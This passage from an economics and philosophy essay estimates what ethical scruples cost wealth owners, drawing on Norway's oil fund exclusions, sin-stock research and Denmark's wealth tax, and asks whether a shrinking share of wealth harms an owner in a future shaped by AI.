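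The cumulative figures make the cost look larger than it is, because they are percentages of the original investment. They are consistent with the yearly figures if the index roughly quadrupled over the twenty years. Someone who invested 100 in 2006 would then have about 400 now, compared with about 402 without the exclusions, a difference of 0.6%.

The table below converts the yearly effects into share odds for two owners who start with equal wealth and differ only in the cost shown. For comparison, the last row shows an owner who spends 3% of its wealth every year.

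| Cost | Effect on yearly growth (percentage points) | Odds after 50 years | Odds after 100 years | Share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product-based exclusions | −0.04 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 49.0% |
| Conduct-based exclusions | +0.01 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 50.2% |
| All ethical exclusions | −0.03 | 0.985 | 0.97 | 49.3% |
| Spending 3% of wealth | −3 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 4.7% |

With a growth gap of 0.03 percentage points a year, the odds would take about 2,300 years to halve. The gap for the whole fund is closer to 0.02 points, because shares make up only 70% of its benchmark and the rest is in bonds.

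Norway's decision to spend the fund's money on pensions and hospitals reduces the fund's growth by up to a hundred times as much as its decision not to own tobacco companies. The government ties its withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation, which it puts at 3% a year, and it aims to withdraw well below that in normal years. In 2026 the withdrawals will pay for about 27% of the central government's budget. A fund that paid out its full 3% return and received no new money would not grow in real terms.

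A gap of 0.02 points is a fractional drag of about 0.7% if the fund earns the expected 3%. It is hard to know whether the gap or the drag would stay the same in an economy that grew much faster. If the drag stayed at 0.7%, the odds would fall by 15% while the rival's wealth multiplied by ten billion. If the gap stayed at 0.02 points and growth rose to 100% a year, the same multiplication would take 23 years and the odds would fall by half a percent. The fund's returns have never been high enough for long enough to show whether the cost rises with them.

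Much of the estimate could also be due to luck. Suppose the exclusions move the benchmark's return up or down by 0.2 points in a typical year. The average over twenty years would then be uncertain by about 0.045 points in either direction, which is more than the measured cost.

Earlier reports gave different figures. The trade magazine IPE reported a total loss of 1.1 points for 2006 to 2016, with product-based exclusions costing close to 1.9. A year later, Portfolio Adviser reported that the total loss had reached 1.6 points and that conduct-based exclusions had added 0.04 points a year. That comes to a lead of about 0.5% over twelve years. The newest figure, 0.01 points a year, comes to only about 0.2% over twenty years. If the manager calculated both figures in the same way, the companies that the fund dropped for bad conduct have slightly outperformed the index since 2017. The gain from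 excluding them looked like a growth-rate effect in 2017, but it now looks more like a small one-time gain that is wearing off.

The fund also sells some companies on financial grounds, which is not a values tax because a growth maximizer with the same information would have sold them too. Since 2012, it has made 633 decisions to sell or avoid companies because it thought their treatment of workers, forests or tax authorities made them bad investments. Norges Bank Investment Management estimates that these decisions have raised the return on shares by 0.01 percentage points a year, although they lowered it by 0.04 points in 2025.

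### Changing the rules when the cost rises

In November 2025, Norway stopped adding companies to the list. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) reports that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared the fund's independent ethics council might recommend selling Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government. The seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shareholdings. Stoltenberg also said that the United States had voiced concern after the fund sold its stake in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel used in the Palestinian territories. Selling shares on ethical grounds can therefore damage an owner's relations with a powerful government as well as reduce its investment returns.

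Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) valued the technology holdings in question at up to $230 billion, or 11% of the fund, and said they included its most profitable shares. If such holdings earned two percentage points a year more than the rest of the fund, excluding them would cost the fund 0.22 points a year. That is about ten times the cost of all its exclusions so far, and would lower the odds to 0.80 after a century.

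Whether the fund would have had to sell is disputed. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the ethics council in protest, told Bloomberg that the minister's decision "had no root in reality" (*Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says*, 2025).

A committee that reviewed the rules reported in October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) describes proposals under which the fund would normally try to influence a company before excluding it, and could again buy nuclear-weapons makers based in recognized nuclear states allied with Norway. Excluding weapons makers has cost the fund more than any other exclusion. Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) reports that the committee would also let economic considerations override ethical ones, which a Nordic center for sustainable finance expects to weaken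 the fund's climate rules in practice. The proposals still have to go through a public consultation and then to parliament.

The owner suspended its scruple when the cost seemed likely to rise, so the 0.03 points are a poor guide to what scruples would cost an owner that kept to them. An owner that suspends its scruples in this way will never record a large cost from its values, but it protects its share of wealth by giving up some of what it valued.

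### The dispute over sin stocks

The record is longer for alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) argued that pension funds, universities and other institutions in the public eye avoid these "sin stocks" because they fear disapproval. With fewer buyers, the shares sell for less, so investors willing to own them earn higher returns.

"The Price of Sin" compared American sin stocks with companies in similar industries between 1965 and 2006, after allowing for size, past returns and other traits that predict returns. The sin stocks earned between 0.26 and 0.29 percentage points a month more, depending on the method, or more than 3% a year. Tobacco companies might have distorted this result, since their legal battles may have ended better than investors expected. Excluding tobacco companies, the advantage was 2.5% a year. The advantage was about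 the same in Canada and seven European countries, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

Ownership patterns support their explanation. Institutions held about 23% of the average sin stock and 28% of comparable companies. Mutual funds and independent advisers, who have more reason to look for bargains and less to fear from protesters, held no less than usual. Hong and Kacperczyk caution that gambling companies may also have had unexpectedly good news in these decades, in which case even 2.5% is too high.

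An owner who avoids sin stocks loses the premium on them multiplied by the share of its portfolio they would have filled. In *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi 2017), alcohol, tobacco, gambling and weapons stocks together average 2.2% of the value of the world's developed stock markets. At a premium of 2.5%, leaving them out costs about 0.055 percentage points a year, which brings the odds to 0.95 after a century. That annual loss is close to the Norwegian fund's loss on its product-based exclusions.

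A growth maximizer might beat the whole market by putting everything into sin stocks. If they earned a steady premium of 2.5 points a year, an owner who avoided them would have odds of only 0.08 after a century. But the maximizer could not keep this up once it owned more than a percent or two of all shares. There would not be enough sin stocks to buy, and its purchases would push up their prices and eliminate the premium, which exists only because many other investors stay away.

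Blitz and Fabozzi doubt that sin stocks earn a premium of their own. Using American data from 1963 to 2016 and global data from 1990, they tested whether sin stocks still did unusually well after accounting for factors, which are traits shared by groups of shares that have earned high returns in the past. When they adjusted only for movements of the whole market, American sin stocks earned an extra 0.47% a month. When they added two newer factors, for companies that are highly profitable and companies that invest cautiously, the extra return shrank until they could no longer distinguish it from zero. In Europe it turned slightly negative, and in Japan it had not been reliable even before they added these factors.

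An owner who simply drops sin stocks from its portfolio has the same expected loss under both explanations, and Blitz and Fabozzi accept that doing so lowers expected return. Whether the owner can recover the loss depends on which explanation is right. If sin stocks pay well because others shun them, only owners willing to hold them can earn the extra return. If they pay well because the companies are profitable and expand slowly, an owner can buy other companies with the same traits, and the values tax falls to almost nothing.

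Newer work has not settled this. Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, repeated the original study with more recent data and found that the pattern had not faded. Most such patterns fade after publication because investors exploit them. The persistence of this one would make sense if responsible investing had driven away still more buyers in the meantime.

*The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) tested the idea on the companies that the Norwegian fund excludes, which many other institutions also avoid. These companies earned about 5% a year more than their risk would predict. Companies the fund had readmitted earned no such premium afterward, as expected if being shunned makes shares cheap. But the study found no evidence that the fund's own decisions caused the premium. An excluded company's share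 price dipped for a day and then recovered.

A premium of 5% seems hard to reconcile with the fund's figures. If the excluded companies made up 2% of the index, for example, excluding them would cost 0.1 percentage points a year, about three times what the fund reports. The gap may arise partly because the 5% is a risk-adjusted return. A stock that fluctuates less than the market can earn more than its risk predicts without earning more than other stocks, and sin stocks do tend to fluctuate less. An owner's wealth share depends on the unadjusted return and its fluctuations, so the fund's figure is more relevant for an owner of its kind.

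The cost also depends on how many investments an owner rules out. Blitz and Fabozzi mention a study that found no advantage for sin stocks, but nearly half of its "sin" portfolio was nuclear power, which most investors would not include. Hong and Kacperczyk cite an estimate for a much stricter rule, buying only mutual funds with a social mission. The restriction is as bad as losing 0.3% a month for an investor who believes that a few factors drive returns, and more than 1% a month for one who believes that some fund managers have skill, because so few managers remain to choose from. These figures include the discomfort of extra risk, so not all of the loss would show up as slower growth.

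### Differences in returns between households

The returns that investors give up for their values are small compared with the ordinary differences in returns between investors. Fagereng, Guiso, Malacrino and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used twelve years of Norwegian wealth-tax records to calculate individual returns for the whole population. People's average returns on net worth had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Returns varied widely even among people who owned the same narrow type of asset, so risk preferences cannot explain all of the variation.

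People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned yearly returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Part of this gap exists because people who earn high returns become rich. Differences in returns also persisted from year to year, and parents with high returns tended to have children with high returns. Fagereng and colleagues attribute the persistence partly to stable habits of risk-taking and the size of people's fortunes, and partly to financial knowledge and a talent for business.

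A gap of ten points lasting fifty years would reduce the poorer household's odds by a factor of about 150. The wealth of actual households doesn't diverge like this for long, because people earn wages, spend their savings in old age and leave the rest to heirs who may invest differently. Twelve years of records are enough to show that a difference persists, but not that it is permanent.

Inheritance could turn such a drag into a level effect. If a one-point gap halved with each thirty-year generation, the odds would settle at 55% of their starting value. An AI system that followed the same investment policy for centuries would keep the whole gap.

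The Norwegian data also suggest why nobody has noticed values taxes among ordinary investors. A gap of a few hundredths of a percentage point is too small to notice when investors' returns differ by ten or twenty points. If owners all had equally capable AI, their returns would no longer differ because of knowledge or talent, though they might still differ because of the size of their wealth. Differences in what owners want would then explain a much larger share of the remaining variation.

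### Denmark's wealth tax

A wealth tax is the closest thing to an experiment with a constant drag on growth, because it takes a fixed fraction of a fortune every year. Denmark's was once among the highest in the world. Its top rate was 2.2% a year until a reform that began in 1989 cut it to 1%, and the country abolished the tax in 1997.

Jakobsen, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2020) studied the reform in *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation*. They compared people of similar wealth whom the reform affected differently, because the rich might have pulled ahead of everyone else even without it. Two features of the law made this possible. The reform doubled the tax-free allowance for married couples but not for single people, so some couples stopped paying the tax while equally wealthy single people still paid it. A ceiling on total taxes had also kept some of the very rich from paying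 the full wealth tax, so the cut made less difference to them than to others with similar fortunes.

In both comparisons, the people whose tax fell more later accumulated more wealth, and the effect was larger among the very rich. Jakobsen and colleagues then fitted a model of lifetime saving to these results and used it to project wealth over the long run. The projected wealth of the richest responded strongly to their after-tax return.

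Part of such a response would occur even if owners kept spending the same fraction of their wealth. Lowering the tax by 1.2 percentage points lets a fortune grow 1.2 points faster, which makes it 10% larger after eight years and 43% larger after thirty than it would otherwise have been. Changes in spending can enlarge or reduce this effect. Suppose an owner earns 5% and spends 2%, so that the fortune grows at 3%, and a new cost takes 1.2% a year. If the owner finds saving less worthwhile and raises spending to 2.5%, the growth gap widens from 1.2 points to 1.7. If the owner wants to leave a fortune of a certain size and cuts spending to 0.8%, the gap closes completely. The Danish results suggest that the first reaction was stronger among the wealthiest.

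A burdened owner could react in the same way. If its scruples lower its returns, it has less reason to save and may spend more now. But this depends on its preferences. The logarithmic traders in Blume and Easley's model spend the same fraction of their wealth whatever it earns, so a drag on their returns would lower their wealth's growth rate by the same amount.

The study covers only about eight years after the reform began, and the long-run effect comes from the model. It also measures taxable wealth. A lower tax gives people less reason to hide or undervalue what they own, so some of the measured growth may be wealth they already had.

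### From these owners to owners served by AI

None of these studies directly measures a values tax on owners who reinvest through advanced AI, partly because the growth they cover was slow. The Norwegian benchmark has doubled about twice since 2006, which an economy growing at 100% a year would do in under seventeen months. In Yan's calibrations of market selection, even large mistakes can take a long time to show up in the distribution of wealth, and a drag of less than 1% would be hard to detect over only two doublings.

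Outside income also hid or offset the costs. Danish and Norwegian households earned wages, and the oil fund received oil revenue. According to the Norwegian government, the state paid 327 billion kroner more into the fund in 2025 than it took out. That was about 1.5% of the fund's value, or roughly seventy times the typical annual cost of its exclusions.

The largest difference may be that all these owners shared the same markets and lived under similar laws. The oil fund gives up shares in a few companies but still owns part of thousands of others and benefits from the same inventions as everyone else. Its exclusions show the cost of not profiting from other people's misconduct, but not what a company loses by refusing to commit fraud itself, because the law already forbids its competitors to commit fraud. An owner whose AI runs its factories directly would have to choose whether to commit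 fraud, perhaps while competing with rivals that no court could reach.

AI might lower the cost of an owner's scruples by finding substitutes for whatever the owner refuses to buy, or raise it by finding profitable but harmful activities that nobody had thought of. If the oil fund's 0.7% drag still applied, an owner who started with as much wealth as its rival would hold about 45% of their combined wealth by the time the rival had grown from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's entire output.

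## Whether a shrinking share matters to an owner who is still getting richer

In the running example, the burdened owner grows at 9% a year and becomes 8,100 times richer in a century. Its share of wealth still falls from 50% to 27%, because its rival becomes 22,000 times richer. One can test whether the fall itself does harm by holding the owner's wealth constant and imagining the rival ten times as rich. If the owner would then lose something it cares about, such as land, safety or a say in the law, its share matters as well as its absolute wealth; otherwise, only its absolute wealth matters.

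In 2004, Bostrom distinguished two senses of being outcompeted. In the first, the fitter competitors gradually obtain the resources that others started with, until the others run out and die. In the second, the others survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, but hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. A growth gap alone leads only to the second. The first requires that the owner also lose what it already has, through costs it cannot afford, bad bargains or theft. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a decline of the second kind for humanity as a whole and calls it "peaceful human disempowerment". Humans would lose relative wealth, prestige and authority, but would live alongside AIs without violence and keep at least some of their rights.

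*Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2019) uses inventories of dead nobles' property to estimate that the Swedish nobility owned 29% of the country's private wealth in 1750 and 5% in 1900. The ratio of nobles' wealth to everyone else's fell as it would have if their wealth had grown 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly. Nobles as a group were still richer in 1900 than in 1750 if Sweden's private wealth had grown at least sixfold. The decline was very uneven. Nobles still owned the biggest fortunes in Sweden in 1900, but a large minority of them were no richer than the average Swede.

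### Goals that a small part of a large fortune can meet

An owner has little reason to mind the second kind of decline if its goals need only a limited amount of wealth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call such values "resource-satiable". Their example is paying every person on Earth $40,000 a year. For this to take only 5% of world output, the economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings.

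For an owner with a goal like this, a constant drag on growth mostly delays reaching it. Six doublings take 42 years at 10% growth and 46 years at 9%. If the burdened owner started with half of the world economy, after a century of growth at 9% it could pay everyone alive in 2017 the $40,000 with less than a thousandth of its output. Its rival would by then be almost three times as rich, but that would make no difference to the recipients.

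Growth can also make a weak preference effective. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people who want cheap meat and only slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. Once it is rich enough, any concern for animals, however slight, leads the planner to discourage the practice. The same reasoning applies to generosity. If 0.1% of a very rich state's output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, raising its giving from zero to 0.1% would matter far more than raising it from 0.1% to 10%.

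A growth maximizer gives nothing to other people's goals, so their satiable goals depend on someone else keeping some wealth, even if a tiny share would be enough. Bostrom (2004) adds that when a million people all want good lives to continue in the distant future, each may leave the expense to the others, so that nobody pays.

### Unclaimed resources and values that always want more

Bostrom thinks the second kind of decline would be unacceptable even if the losers survived. Even if they kept all their property, he argues, there would be "a tremendous loss of opportunity", because their competitors would consume space, sunlight and matter that the losers could have put to better use. Strict property rights might confine the damage to resources the losers never owned. But that includes nearly everything in the universe, and in a race for space the faster competitors would eventually be the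 first to reach whatever was left.

How much an owner loses in this way depends on how the value of an outcome rises with resources. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* separates ethical views by this relationship. Some views place an upper limit on how good things can get. Others, such as the version of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's happiness and values a gamble at its average result, have no limit, because more resources can always support more happy people.

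Suppose that two owners are about to divide a million unclaimed star systems. The burdened owner would get half of them if it kept pace with its rival, but its values slow it down and it gets 5%. Consider two versions of this owner. The first wants a fixed population to live as well as possible. A hundred systems would get it halfway to everything it wants, and each further system adds less than the one before:

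fraction of its goal achieved = systems / (systems + 100)

The second wants as many happy lives as possible, and every system supports the same number of them. The table gives the results for several shares.

| Share of the million systems | Systems | First owner: fraction of its goal achieved | Second owner: value compared with a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 99.98% | 100% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 99.8% | 10% |
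| 0.5% | 5,000 | 98% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 33% | 0.01% |

If its share falls from 50% to 5%, the first owner loses less than 0.2% of its goal, while the second loses 90% of what it could have had. The first owner's share still matters, because if the total is fixed and the share keeps falling, the owner eventually has too little even for modest goals.

The second owner's 50,000 star systems are a terrible result compared with an even split, but they are vastly more than anyone owns today. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating the future as either nearly perfect or nearly worthless, because different groups may divide its resources. An owner who values every system equally should agree, since 5% of the systems is worth 5% as much to it as all of them.

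The loss has a different cause when the total is not fixed. In the running example, the burdened owner's share falls to 5% after 294 years, and its wealth is then about a nineteenth of what it would have been at 10% growth. For an owner who always wants more, that is an even larger loss than in the table. But under constant returns, none of the missing wealth went to the rival, and the owner would have had just as little if the rival had never existed. The owner gave up that wealth for the sake of its values, and may well think it was worth it.

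A faster-growing rival can even make an owner richer. Bostrom points out that agents who reduce others' share of resources may still benefit them by increasing the total, and suggests that property-owning robots without feelings could do this. If trade with such robots made the total twenty times larger but cut an owner's share from 50% to 5%, the owner would have twice as much as before.

Differences of this kind also give owners something to trade. Suppose the burdened owner can choose between a guaranteed 5% of the million systems and a one in five chance of getting half, and otherwise nothing. An owner who values every system equally should gamble, which yields 10% on average. An owner with the limited goal should take the guarantee, because it achieves nearly all of that goal, while the gamble achieves only a fifth of it on average. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think most people feel this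 way about power and would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives.

### Bidding for things that stay scarce

Even in an economy where robots build more robots, the amount of coastline is fixed. Trammell and Patel suggest that the extremely rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. If both owners in the running example spend 1% of their wealth each year on renting beaches, then after a century the burdened owner spends 8,100 times as much as at the start. Rents have risen 15,000-fold along with total spending on beaches, so the burdened owner can afford only 54% as much beach as before. Its share of the beaches has fallen from 50% to 27%, just as its share of wealth has.

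An owner with modest goals is safe only if the things it needs become cheaper relative to its wealth. Food, energy and living space might not, if they all require land that rivals want for solar panels and factories. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a crowded future in which most humans scrape by on their savings and can't afford the medicine and other marvels around them. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of the book, argues that this is unlikely because people with some investments would do quite well if nobody stole their property or tricked them out of it. That seems right for investments that keep pace with prices. But an owner's wealth could still grow more slowly than the price of land if it earns too little or spends too much of its returns.

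Buying early would solve much of the problem. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People who already own the land they need do not have to outbid anyone for it later, and they gain if its price rises. Bengtsson and colleagues give a Belgian example in an earlier version of their study, *The Wealth of the Richest* (2017). Landed property fell from 60% of Belgium's national wealth in 1846 to 20% in 1913, but land values were rising fast, and the noble landowners remained part of the economic elite.

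The rival's wealth also affects what the economy produces. Carlsmith says that markets satisfy people's preferences in proportion to the resources behind them. As the burdened owner's share shrinks, a smaller fraction of the world's research goes into the things it wants. The amount of that research may still grow, so this is a serious loss only if the owner wants something that has to keep up with what the rival is buying, such as a defense against new weapons.

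Some desires depend only on relative position. *When Wanting the Best Is Bad* calls the desire to have the best, the most or the only one of something "exclusionary", because satisfying it prevents anyone else from having the same thing. The economist Robert Frank compares competition in private consumption to an arms race. If two people each want the larger house and both double their spending, neither gets what they wanted. A burdened owner with desires like these loses as soon as its rival pulls ahead, no matter how rich it becomes. *When Wanting the Best Is Bad* recommends having as few such desires as possible, which would protect the owner with little sacrifice.

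### Whether the property stays safe

All the arguments for indifference assume that the owner keeps what it has. Bostrom questions whether the losers could, in the long run, stop their competitors from engulfing them and taking their property. He expects both sides to steal sometimes, with a net flow of property to the more productive side. The theft might happen through a coup or a series of small attacks. The richer side could also take property legally by persuading governments to pass laws in its favor.

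Military strength depends on relative wealth. Trammell and Ho (*Controlling the capital after AGI*, 2026) worry that in a world of self-replicating autonomous drones, the wealthiest could easily turn their resources into undue political or economic influence. An advantage for defenders would help, but a constant growth gap eventually overcomes it. Suppose both owners spend the same fraction of their wealth on weapons, and a defender can hold out against an attacker up to ten times as strong. With a growth gap of one percentage point, the burdened owner is safe for 230 years, or 460 if defenders can resist attackers a hundred times as strong. A deterrent that works against an enemy of any size, as nuclear weapons may today, would last longer. Carlsmith adds that a rival might value weapons for their own sake, in which case no treaty could end the arms race.

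On the other hand, a poorer owner is less worth robbing. If the burdened owner has half of all wealth, seizing it would double the rival's wealth, the equivalent of seven years of ordinary growth. If the burdened owner has 5%, the rival would gain only six months' growth. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that attempts to grab a grossly disproportionate share provoke opposition, and that the possible losses could easily outweigh the gain. It also argues that people want extra wealth less once their desires have been met. A growth maximizer's desire for wealth has no such limit, so only the risk of losses in a fight would restrain it, and that risk is small when the victim is weak.

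The law might protect the weaker owner instead. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country supports large groups whose labor is not highly valued, especially the elderly. If one rich citizen cheats on their taxes, the others in effect organize against the cheat by paying the taxes that fund the courts. But this protection might fail if a single rival owned 95% of everything.

Democracy might not help either. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn consider a society that gives digital minds the vote and lets anyone create them. A rich owner could then make millions of copies of a mind that shares the owner's opinions, and voting power would depend on who was able and willing to pay for voters. To prevent this, the society would have to restrict either the vote or the right to create new minds.

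History does not settle how closely power follows wealth. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), like Duvenaud, compares today's owners to the landowners whom industrialists overtook. But Swedish nobles kept much of their influence. They lost their exclusive right to the 120 highest public offices in 1809 but continued to dominate them. After a reform in 1865–66 abolished their separate house of parliament, they remained heavily overrepresented in the political elite. They had connections and prestige that a foundation or an AI-run fund might lack.

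*On owning galaxies* accepts that property rights may not survive advanced AI, but defends their survival as one of many possible scenarios. Even with a 0.1% chance each year of losing everything, an owner has only a 37% chance of still owning anything after a thousand years. It has some chance of keeping its property forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. A growing gap in power would tend to raise those risks.

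The risk of confiscation matters most to an owner with limited goals. Once it has nearly everything it wants, further growth brings it almost nothing, while confiscation would take everything it has. It should be willing to give up much of its future share for lasting security, and it has the most to offer while it is still about as rich as its rival. Bostrom thinks advanced agents might be able to prove that they had permanently bound themselves to an alliance. If so, rival coalitions preparing for war would compete for members, and some weaker agents could get permanent protection by joining the winning side.

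Trammell and Ho discuss a more direct safeguard, in which each citizen owns valuable equipment and a device that can shut it down or even destroy it. They compare this to a strike, which gives workers influence because they can stop production. An owner with 5% of all wealth could then do great damage if its equipment were hard to replace. Trammell and Ho warn that badly designed switches on critical infrastructure would be immensely risky, and a rival with enough time and money could build replacements without a switch.
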